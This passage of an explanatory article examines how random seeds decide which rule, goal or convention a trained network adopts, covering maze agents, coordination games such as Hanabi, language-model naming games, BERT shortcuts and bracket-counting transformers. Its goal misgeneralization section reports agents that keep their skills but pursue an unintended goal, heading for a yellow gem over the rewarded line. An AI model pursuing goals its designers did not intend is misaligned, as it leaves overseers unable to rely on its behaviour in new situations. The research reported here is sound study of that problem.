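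The training method can favour one reading even when the objective does not. Suppose the left thermometer uses a scale on which every deviation is 1.5 times as large. It carries the same information, and the network can still reach zero loss with either reading, but the left chain grows 1.5 times as fast. With two layers and the same random starts, the left reading makes the larger contribution in about 98% of runs. With three layers it does so in only about 63%, because the factor of 1.5 only multiplies the left chain's starting value in the comparison. Starting the weights a thousand times closer to zero raises the two-layer figure to more than 99.9% but leaves the three-layer figure unchanged, so small starting weights do not always reduce the role of chance.

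With equal scales, the two thermometers are interchangeable, and the network learns to use each one in half of training runs. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a general form of this. If the training data, the loss and the distribution of starting weights are all unchanged by some transformation, and the architecture is not biased against it, then the distribution of trained networks is also unchanged by it, at every moment of training and for networks of any width. A single network may break the symmetry, but the average of the networks from all possible random starts does not. For the one-unit network, this average outputs half of each input and has a loss of 0.25, half that of any individual network.

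Many researchers create such symmetric data deliberately, a practice called *data augmentation*. For instance, they add rotated copies of every image to a training set, hoping the network will learn to ignore rotation. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (2023) finds that augmentation gives the same symmetric points of zero gradient as building the symmetry into the architecture. But training may not end at one of those points. According to *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024), an individual network can be expected to be only approximately symmetric, and only on inputs like those in the training data.

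The theorem can also be used to check for hidden biases. If 70 of 100 seeds produce networks that rely on the left thermometer, something in the data, the architecture or the starting weights almost certainly favours it, because equally likely choices would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in ten thousand experiments.

### Signs of a pitchfork-like choice

Different seeds can also give different behaviour because some runs failed or because small random effects accumulated throughout training. The examples above suggest three things to look for in repeated runs, such as those in the next two sections.

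Runs that behave differently should have almost the same loss on the training objective. If one group has a clearly higher loss, those runs are probably stuck, as at the poor minima of the ReLU network. The longer training lasts, the smaller the difference must be, because the one-unit network eventually finds even a slightly better direction.

If a pitchfork breaks the symmetry, the outcomes should form separate clusters. In the three-layer thermometer network, nearly all responses are close to 1 or −1. The two-layer network's responses cover the whole range, with more of them toward the ends. The one-unit network with an exact tie ends up in every direction equally often. Its starting point breaks a task symmetry, but the possible outcomes form a continuous range, while a pitchfork has two branches. The clusters must also appear in the networks' behaviour, because parameter symmetries scatter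 the weights even when the networks compute the same function.

Finally, there should be a limited period during which a small disturbance can change the outcome. In the three-layer network whose chains start at 0.0011 and 0.0010, a push of slightly more than 0.0001 to the smaller chain reverses the choice. Once the larger chain reaches 0.1, reversing the choice takes a push of about 0.09, roughly 900 times as large. At that point the loss has fallen by only about 0.2%, so the loss curve would still look like a plateau.

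## Do agents trained the same way end up with different goals?

Researchers have tested whether a trained agent's goal is arbitrary by repeating the training with different random seeds, then putting each agent in a situation where the possible goals lead to different places. They used *reinforcement learning*, which makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. We can check their results for the three signs of a pitchfork-like choice: nearly equal scores in training, separate clusters of behaviour, and a limited period in which a small disturbance can change the outcome.

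### Yellow lines and yellow gems

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line. In these mazes, heading for yellow objects earns the same reward as heading for lines. They then tested the agents in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps its skills but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

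They report that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across seeds. In another game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agents learned to run to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Running right is apparently easier to learn than getting the coin, so the two goals are not symmetric, and the training method favours running right whatever the seed. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

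Colour and shape are not mirror images either, so a similar bias could explain why the mouse preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more complicated explanation. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking erased the red line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

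They therefore built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. A typical experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent ran through the same 1,000 new mazes.

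The researchers recorded how often an agent reached a given object first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, while one that moved at random needed 96. An agent heading for one object runs over the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference. All the agents in this table had learned to reach a yellow line:

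| Background | Test | Behaviour of the 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly prefer the gem, and several have no preference |
| Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many prefer the line and others the gem |
| Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some lose much of their skill |
| Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference |

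The first three rows describe the same 100 agents. If they had learned to follow yellow, they would have preferred the gem to the green line as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to the way the agent receives images, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line on a black background looks the same in the red and green grids, and an agent can find it equally well with either.

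The tests separate the two kinds of agent because a red line on a black background is invisible in the green grid. An agent that relies on that grid sees only the gem and goes to it. The apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of grid. If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. They do, but the first preference accounts for only 56% of the variation in the second.

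### What the pixels decided and what the seed decided

The pixels determined which options an agent had. A yellow line shows up in two grids against a black background, and against a textured one it can also show up in the blue grid as a dark mark. The maze's background textures also made some options more likely than others, because they are not evenly spread across the three colours. With textures, nearly all the agents that had a preference chose the gem over the red line, which suggests that most of them relied mainly on the green grid. With black backgrounds, the results for red lines and green lines against the gem became much more alike. The textures acted like the bias h in the imperfect pitchfork, and black backgrounds removed most of that bias.

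Some bias remained even with black backgrounds. Agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some skill in that test, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colours of the maze walls or the mouse may be responsible. So swapping red and green is only approximately a symmetry of the task.

Within these limits, the seed determined which grid an agent relied on. A single test can hide such differences between seeds, which helps explain why Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across seeds. With textures, most agents behave alike when tested with a red line, but the same agents differ from one another when tested with a green line.

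The explanation based on colour grids is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red grid, and expected them all to learn the same thing. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents went for the line and half for the gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red grid, so an agent that looked only for brightness there should have had no preference. The researchers say they cannot explain the result.

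This experiment shows the three signs only partly. Agents with opposite preferences were about equally skilled in the green-line test, which suggests they had similar training scores. But their preferences did not fall into two clean clusters. With black backgrounds, many agents had no strong preference between red and green, like the two-layer thermometer networks whose responses covered the whole range. The researchers tested the agents only after training, so the results don't show when the choice happened.

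Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. It ran through 1,000 mazes with that pair, so the preference was not a sampling accident. But with only one case in 512, the true rate of such agents could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. They also searched a large set of measurements for anything unusual, and such a search is likely to turn up some odd agent. Agent-439 is not one of two mirror-image branches, but it shows that a seed can produce a goal that did not appear in hundreds of other runs.

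### Levers that pay the same

When two agents must cooperate, an arbitrary choice made in training can cause problems later. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players, who cannot communicate, each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they share its payoff. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

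In *self-play*, an algorithm trains the two players together. The more often one player pulls lever 3, the more the other gains by pulling it too, so a small initial preference for one lever grows until both players always pull it. A pair that settles on any of the nine best levers scores 1 point, the maximum. But if we pair players from two different training runs, they match only if both runs ended on the same lever. If all nine are equally likely, that happens one time in nine, and the average score is 0.11.

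Hu and colleagues propose *other-play*, which trains each player with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' strategies, J the expected score, and φ any relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. The algorithm maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ. The nine equal levers can trade places in any order, but the tenth cannot trade places with any of them because it pays a different amount. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability q, the average score is

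0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is 0.9 when q = 1 and 0.11 when q = 0. The 0.9 lever, which self-play has no reason to choose, is the best one because both players can identify it without having agreed on anything. (The formula has a second, lower peak at q = 0, and a method that only climbs uphill would end there if it started below q ≈ 0.11.)

Over 30 seeds, the other-play agents coordinated on the 0.9 lever, both in training and with separately trained partners. The self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with separately trained partners. The lever game clearly shows two of the three signs, since every self-play run earns the same score and the possible outcomes are separate levers. Hu and colleagues did not test how long the choice of lever stays open.

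### Conventions in a card game

Each lever is a different outcome, so self-play agents from different runs have different goals. In more complicated games, separately trained agents may pursue the same goal but follow incompatible *conventions*, which are arbitrary rules for working together. Hu and colleagues studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour and number to help each other play cards in the right order. The best possible score is 25. Any swap of the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so they used these swaps as the relabellings.

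For each training method, they trained 12 agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs. They then compared how well agents scored with their training partners (self-play) and with other agents trained by the same method (*cross-play*). SAD is an existing training method for Hanabi, and the auxiliary task also trains the agent to predict whether its own cards are playable.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
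|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents' self-play scores are nearly the same, so the differences in cross-play can't be predicted from them. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean "play the second card". All these agents were trying to get a high score, so they had the same goal in any ordinary sense, but they used different signalling codes to reach it.

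The cross-play scores don't isolate the effect of the seed, because the agents also differed in network design. Hu and colleagues cite a published self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed. Because they picked this agent for its good cross-play, its drop of 3 points may be smaller than usual.

Other-play also helped in games with people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with the published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

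### What if nobody knows the symmetries?

Other-play requires a list of the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this list and that finding the symmetries is itself an optimization problem. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) stress that the search is computationally hard, and their paper *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* proposes a method that does not need the symmetries. In *k-level reasoning*, a level-1 player learns the best response to a random player, a level-2 player learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Hu and colleagues had tried this and got poor cross-play, but Cui and colleagues report competitive results in Hanabi when they train all the levels together.

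The method does not solve the lever game, however. Against a partner who pulls levers at random, each of the nine best levers earns 0.1 on average and the tenth earns 0.09. A level-1 player therefore picks one of the nine, and nothing in the game determines which one.

A list of symmetries can also be too short. Hu and colleagues found that one of their other-play agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours cannot discourage this convention, because it works the same way for every colour. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses this by learning transformations that preserve the expected score, including some that do more than relabel the game. In Hanabi, applying 11 learned transformations to strategies trained with them lowered the average score only from 23.59 to 23.34.

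Language models add a different problem, because the levers and signals come with names. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a small game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light without losing points. They score 10 points if both interpret the light the same way and −10 if they interpret it in opposite ways. The first player can instead remove a wall, which lets the second see the animal and guarantees them 5 points. Players who each choose a code for the light at random would average zero, so removing the wall is better for partners who have not agreed on a code.

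Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for "cat", which worked when it played with itself. In one recorded game, GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as "dog". In its written reasoning, each model described its own convention as the usual or natural one. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

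Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs that play both roles. Programs written by the same model often failed to coordinate with each other. The weights were identical, so the differences came from random sampling when the model wrote its answers. This kind of split in behaviour arises when someone uses the model, not during training, and it can happen with every use.

Models can also differ in whether they choose a lever by its payoff or by its marking. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. Both were easy to identify, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid 1.01, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

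Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy similar to other-play. They gave the agents a short written instruction to avoid any convention that could be replaced with a different but equivalent one. The model has to recognise the symmetries itself. With this instruction, the agents consistently removed the wall. But in games that gave the players time to develop a convention, the instruction made them choose the safe option and never develop one.

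### Language models that agree on a name

If agents play repeatedly, they can settle on a convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a language model in a *naming game*. In each interaction, two randomly paired copies each chose a name from the same list of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy's prompt described only its last five interactions and did not mention that the copy belonged to a group.

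The model's weights never changed. What changed was the copies' memories, much as the number of scouts committed to each site changes in a honeybee swarm. In tests with four models, populations at first used several letters about equally often, then one letter quickly took over. With three of the models, the whole population agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds (a round is as many interactions as there are copies). Ashery and colleagues describe this as symmetry breaking, because every letter earns the same reward.

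Some letters won more often than others across repeated runs, even though the researchers had shuffled the list for every prompt. To find out why, they reduced the list to Q and M. With an empty memory, no model showed a statistically detectable preference for either letter, but populations of every model still settled on one letter more often than the other.

In Llama 3.1, the bias comes from the way the model responds to its history. After one match, a copy almost always repeats the same letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switches. So far M and Q are interchangeable. After two mismatches, they are not:

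| First interaction (own letter, partner's letter) | Second interaction (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance of returning to the first letter it played |
|---|---|---|
| M, Q | Q, M | 85% for M |
| Q, M | M, Q | 45% for Q |

The two histories are mirror images, so a symmetric rule would give the same percentage in both rows. By the third interaction, the copies choose M about 56% of the time overall, and each extra M makes later matches on M more likely. An individual copy looked unbiased because the researchers had tested it only with an empty memory, but the rule the copies followed was biased, and this biased the population.

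The naming game shows all three signs. The payoffs are exactly equal, and each population ends in complete agreement on one letter as the name. After agreement, changing the name takes much more than a small disturbance. Converting a group required adding copies that always used the other letter, and the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups that had settled on the favoured letter were harder to convert. However, Llama 3.1 populations that started in agreement on the less favoured letter switched without any added copies, so for that model this agreement was not a stable branch.

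Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models would behave the same way if they had seen the naming game in their training data and were repeating its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that populations do not always converge on the same name, whereas they would if the models were repeating a memorised answer. This reply is stronger for the choice of name than for the agreement itself, because models that had learned from their training data that players should copy one another would still agree, with the name left to chance or to a bias.

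### Why larger groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They measured the probability that a model would choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate very large populations. Interaction strengthened some individual biases, reversed others, and created new ones. For example, a single copy of Llama preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

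The favoured word won more often in larger populations, until it won every time. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The population size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome ranged from 2 copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word can depend on the model even when the individual biases are nearly the same. Populations of Qwen and Phi converged on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

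A formula by Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, shows why size matters. In his model, each interaction has a speaker, who names one of two labels, and a listener, who moves a fraction α of the way toward certainty in that label. A bias h multiplies the odds of the first label by e^h every time someone speaks. For N members who begin undecided, the first label wins with probability of about

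1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α))

if each message contains one label. For h = 0.01 and α = 0.2:

| Members, N | Nh/α | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 80 | 4 | 98% |
| 800 | 40 | practically 100% |

A larger group takes longer to agree because each message changes a smaller part of the total opinion. As in the slow sweep of the pitchfork, the extra time makes the outcome depend more on the bias and less on chance, here the random choices of individual speakers.

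Such a bias can be too small to notice in an individual. With h = 0.01, a speaker who would otherwise be undecided picks the favoured label 50.25% of the time. Ashery and colleagues used 10,000 samples for most of their models, but even that many could not reliably distinguish this from 50%, since chance moves the measured share by about half a percentage point. Finding no bias in individual agents therefore shows only that any bias is too small for the test to detect, and a bias that small may still affect which label a large group settles on.

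Tanaka ran the naming game with copies of GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 copies, the winning label varied from run to run, but with 800 the population consistently settled on "Cat". His game has no rewards, and each agent is equally likely to meet any other, so the formula does not necessarily predict the population sizes at which outcomes became predictable in Flint and colleagues' experiments.

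## Do networks trained on ambiguous data learn different rules from different seeds?

The seed can also matter for *classifiers*, networks that sort inputs into categories, because they can often reach a high score by any of several rules. These rules are not goals, since a classifier does not steer toward anything, but training selects them in the same way it selects goals. Classifiers allow a cleaner experiment than agents do, because researchers can build a training set that two rules fit equally well and then list the inputs on which the rules disagree.

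### Equal scores, different functions

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, defines this situation in general terms. A *pipeline*, meaning the whole procedure for training and checking a model, is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. The network with two thermometers came from an underspecified pipeline, because the two readings would have agreed in the held-out data too.

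An underspecified pipeline can produce one model that works in use and another that fails, and the usual test cannot tell them apart. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* mentions more familiar reasons why models fail, such as badly chosen training data and training problems that do not match the real one, but those faults are present in every run of a pipeline.

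D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different seeds. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores differed more on corrupted versions of the images. The team made a similar comparison with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. Both comparisons measured the spread of the scores, which shows how much the copies differ but not whether they fall into separate groups.

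### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, is *pretrained* on a large body of text and then *fine-tuned* on examples of one particular task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

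The researchers then tested whether the copies had learned the shortcut of answering "follows" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The shortcut usually works, but it fails when the first sentence is "the doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "the doctor paid the actor". Guessing would score 50% on this test.

| Test | Lowest score among the 100 copies | Highest score |
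|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| All sentence pairs of this kind on which the shortcut fails | 5% | 55% |
| Pairs that swap subject and object | 0% | 66% |

On the standard test, two copies gave the same answer to 93% of the questions on average. The copies were also reasonably consistent on five of the six categories of questions in the syntax test.

The copies seem to differ in how far they rely on the shortcut, rather than falling into two groups with different rules. A copy that had learned to use word order would score close to 100% on the swapped pairs, but the best one scored 66%. McCoy and colleagues think the copies probably vary because the loss has many local minima that attract the network equally.

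Networks trained on artificial tasks have split more clearly between rules. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that trained 100 copies of each of six kinds of network on data consistent with two rules. Some kinds learned the same rule every time. In other kinds, some copies were strongly biased toward one rule and some toward the other.

Like the seed, the training program is an incidental influence on what a network learns. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) fine-tuned BERT for the same task with two training programs and reported overall scores on the same syntax test, where a network that always follows the shortcuts gets 50%. With one program, 16 runs averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With the other, three runs averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the averages is almost four times the larger standard deviation, although both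 programs gave about 84% on the standard test. Four smaller versions of BERT followed the shortcuts whatever the seed, so they scored between 50% and 52%, with hardly any spread.

Pretraining involves random choices too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, with different initial weights and a different order of the text each time. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of several standard language tasks and averaged the results. Google's original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies on most tasks. It beat all of them on one task and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage, which may reflect differences in the set-up as well as chance.

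Sellam and colleagues also propose a way to tell a real effect from chance. Their method repeatedly samples, with replacement, from both the pretraining seeds and the test questions, recomputes the result each time, and uses the variation in those results as the margin of error. With a single copy of BERT, the margin can't include the variation between pretraining runs. They applied the method to gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that it could measure effects that a single copy might miss. Scores on the standard tasks spread over a range rather than falling into groups, but there was no reason to expect groups because those tasks don't set one rule against another.

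### Counting brackets or checking how they nest

The clearest test of a choice between rules uses strings of brackets. A string such as (()()) is properly nested because each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. A network could recognise such strings with a *nesting* rule, which adds one to a running total for each opening bracket, subtracts one for each closing bracket, and checks that the total never drops below zero and ends at zero. It could also use a *counting* rule, which only checks that there are equally many opening and closing brackets. The string )( passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

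Among sequences of 20 brackets, 184,756 pass the counting rule, and one in 11 of those also passes the nesting rule. If the training set leaves out the sequences that pass only the counting rule, the two rules agree on every remaining example.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) used this task to study how chance and training conditions affect the rule a network learns. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning inputs of a kind that was missing from training.) A later paper by most of the same researchers, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes such an experiment in detail and is the source of the figures below. Half of the training sequences passed both rules and half failed both. The 1,000 test sequences passed the counting rule but not the nesting rule, so a network would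 accept all of them if it counted and none if it checked nesting.

They trained 270 *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, much like the penalty λ in the two-weight network. All 270 got at least 99% of the ordinary held-out sequences right. On the test sequences they behaved very differently:

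| Layers | Networks | Rejected none (counting) | Rejected at least 90% (close to nesting) | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 12 judged by the first bracket, and the others mostly counted |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | Most leaned toward nesting |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | Spread widely between the two rules |

The 12 networks in the top row followed an unplanned rule, accepting sequences that began with an opening bracket and rejecting those that began with a closing one. This rule rejects about 55% of the test sequences. (Among 20-bracket sequences that pass only the counting rule, exactly 55% begin with a closing bracket.) It would wrongly accept half of the bad sequences in the training data, so the networks must have used another method there. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar inputs but not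 on unfamiliar ones. All 12 were trained without weight decay, which would tend to remove such leftovers.

No transformation of the task swaps counting and nesting, so there is no reason to expect networks to split evenly between them. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay act like the bias h in the pitchfork. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned to count. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay learned nesting, at least approximately. In each of the five other combinations of weight decay with two or three layers, some networks rejected more than half of the test sequences and others fewer than half, depending on the seed.

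Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks toward counting and two-layer networks toward nesting. The simpler rule therefore depended on the network, although counting is easier to describe.

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as categorical, not a matter of degree, which fits the one-layer networks well but the deeper ones less well. Only 53% of all the networks settled into rejecting either at most 20% or at least 80% of the test sequences before training ended, and only three networks rejected every sequence. The results have one peak at counting and a smaller one near nesting, with many networks in between, so they only partly resemble a choice between two branches.

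The choice of architecture can almost remove the variation between seeds. On the same data, Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Every LSTM that learned the task rejected more than 60% of the test sequences, so none of them had learned to count. An experimenter who had used only LSTMs might have concluded that the data determine the rule.

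The training data also affect how much the seed matters. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained language models on English grammar examples of varying diversity and complexity. Models behaved inconsistently between seeds at intermediate levels of diversity and complexity. Qin and colleagues link stable behaviour on new sentences to a model's commitment to one rule. When rules compete, the outcome varies from run to run, as it does near the balance point of a pitchfork bifurcation.

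### Telling the rule from the inside

Even if two networks give the same answers on all familiar inputs, their internal workings may show which rule each has learned. Li and colleagues looked at how each attention head distributes its attention at the end of a sequence. In some two- and three-layer networks, a head attended differently to brackets where the running count was negative, a distinction that matters for nesting but not for counting.

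Networks with such a head rejected more of the test sequences than networks without one, even when both had the same number of layers and the same weight decay. The researchers identified the heads using only familiar inputs, so they could make a fair guess at how a network would behave on kinds of sequences it had not been trained on.

The heads did not always cause the network to check nesting. When the researchers replaced all the attention patterns with uniform attention, networks with one type of head rejected fewer test sequences, as expected. Networks with another type rejected more, so their attention patterns had been working against the nesting rule they helped to predict. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar inputs by only 0.5 percentage points on average, so an experiment on those inputs alone would have suggested that the patterns hardly matter.

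### Initial weights or the order of the data

Twin studies in genetics compare identical with fraternal twins to separate the influence of genes from other influences. Networks allow a more exact comparison. For each of 18 combinations of settings, Li and colleagues trained a network for every pairing of five sets of initial weights with three orders of the training data. Some pairs of these networks therefore differ only in their initial weights, and others only in the order of the data.

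They held one factor fixed, varied the other, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest share of test sequences rejected. They used only three of the five sets of initial weights, picked at random, because five values tend to have a wider range than three. The two factors had about equally large effects. Gaps of at least 10 percentage points were common, and the largest gap for each factor was more than 90 points.

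In the two-weight linear network, the initial weights alone determined the branch. But two transformers could start from identical weights, see the same 200,000 sequences in a different order, and end up with nearly opposite behaviour on the test. We therefore could not fully predict which rule such a network will learn from its initial weights.

### What makes recurrent networks more alike

A *recurrent neural network* keeps an internal state that it updates at each time step, and neuroscientists use such networks to model how brains might solve a task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on each of four tasks: remembering the last signal on several channels, judging which of two pulses was stronger after a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and tracking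 a position from speed and direction. Including variations of the tasks and the training, they trained 3,400 networks. They trained each network until it reached a fixed error for its task, so the copies performed about equally well.

They measured differences between copies at three levels:

- *Behaviour:* they gave the networks trials with twice the usual length or delay and took the standard deviation of the copies' errors.
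- *Dynamics:* they compared how the internal states of each pair of networks evolved over time.
- *Weights:* they measured the distance between the recurrent weights of each pair, after reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible.

They then varied four factors. *Feature learning* is the extent to which a network reshapes its internal representations during training, as opposed to lazy learning, in which the weights barely change. The regularisers were penalties that push the recurrent weights toward zero or toward a low-rank matrix.

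| Factor increased | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Network size | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Regularisation | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

Harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. To remember the last signal on three channels, which can each be positive or negative, a network needs 8 stable states, one for each combination. With 16 channels it needs 65,536. Harder tasks also move the weights further from their random starting values, which is one reason the final weights of different copies are further apart.

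Stronger feature learning made the copies' internal dynamics more similar but their behaviour on the longer trials less similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference in behaviour was partly due to overfitting, meaning that the networks fitted the training trials so closely that they generalised worse. Networks with similar internal dynamics on familiar trials can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

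The effect of size appeared when the researchers kept the strength of feature learning constant. Widening an ordinary recurrent network makes its learning lazier, which can make the copies' dynamics differ more. In the bracket experiment, the number of attention heads made no significant difference, but this does not contradict the result, because the transformers with four heads had no more weights than those with two. However, three-layer transformers have more weights than two-layer ones, and their behaviour varied more.

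The comparison of weights is a limited test of whether two solutions are equivalent because it accounts for reordered units but not for flipped signs. These networks use tanh units, so part of the distance between two networks may come from sign flips that don't change the function they compute.

Huang and colleagues measure behaviour by standard deviation, which cannot distinguish clusters from a continuous spread. If half the copies have an error of 0 and half an error of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, the same as if the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 1.73. They leave tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions to future work, so they show what makes copies more alike but not whether different copies had learned distinct rules.

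### Larger language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of seeds for models that predict the next word of a text. It extends Pythia, a family of openly available language models, by training 45 new models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size. Training was largely stable from seed to seed, with a few outlying runs, which looks like one group with exceptions rather than two branches.

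Ten runs at each size can easily miss a less common outcome. If one run in ten learned an unusual rule, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten showed it. With the 25 runs of MultiBERTs the chance would be 7%, and with the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT it would be negligible. Van der Wal and colleagues changed the initial weights and the order of the data together, so their main runs can't separate the effects of the two. EleutherAI, which publishes the Pythia models, also offers versions of the 160-million-weight model in which only the seed for the initial weights differs from the original.

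*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the predictions of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more similar again, and this happened faster the larger the models were. The predictions of smaller models never did. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and content words. Because frequent words make up much of any text, an average over all words can hide differences in how models treat unusual subjects.

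Even if pretraining is stable across seeds, later stages may be less so, and a chatbot's stated values and willingness to refuse harmful requests depend heavily on fine-tuning. The 100 copies of BERT shared every pretrained weight but still differed in how they handled word order after fine-tuning, because the examples hardly penalised the shortcut. A similar experiment on values would fine-tune one pretrained model many times with different seeds, confirm that the copies behave alike in ordinary conversations, and then test them on dilemmas that the fine-tuning examples don't resolve. If the answers fell into a few distinct groups, the seed would have determined which of several things like goals each copy learned, whereas continuous variation would mean that the seed only changed how strongly each copy favoured one answer.

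## When does the choice become fixed, and can it be reversed?

The bracket transformers could start from identical weights and still end up with nearly opposite behaviour, so their choice of rule became fixed some time after training began. We can calculate how much harder a choice in the pitchfork becomes to reverse, but for networks researchers have to measure this by disturbing training runs at different times and checking whether the outcome changes.

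### The price of changing branches

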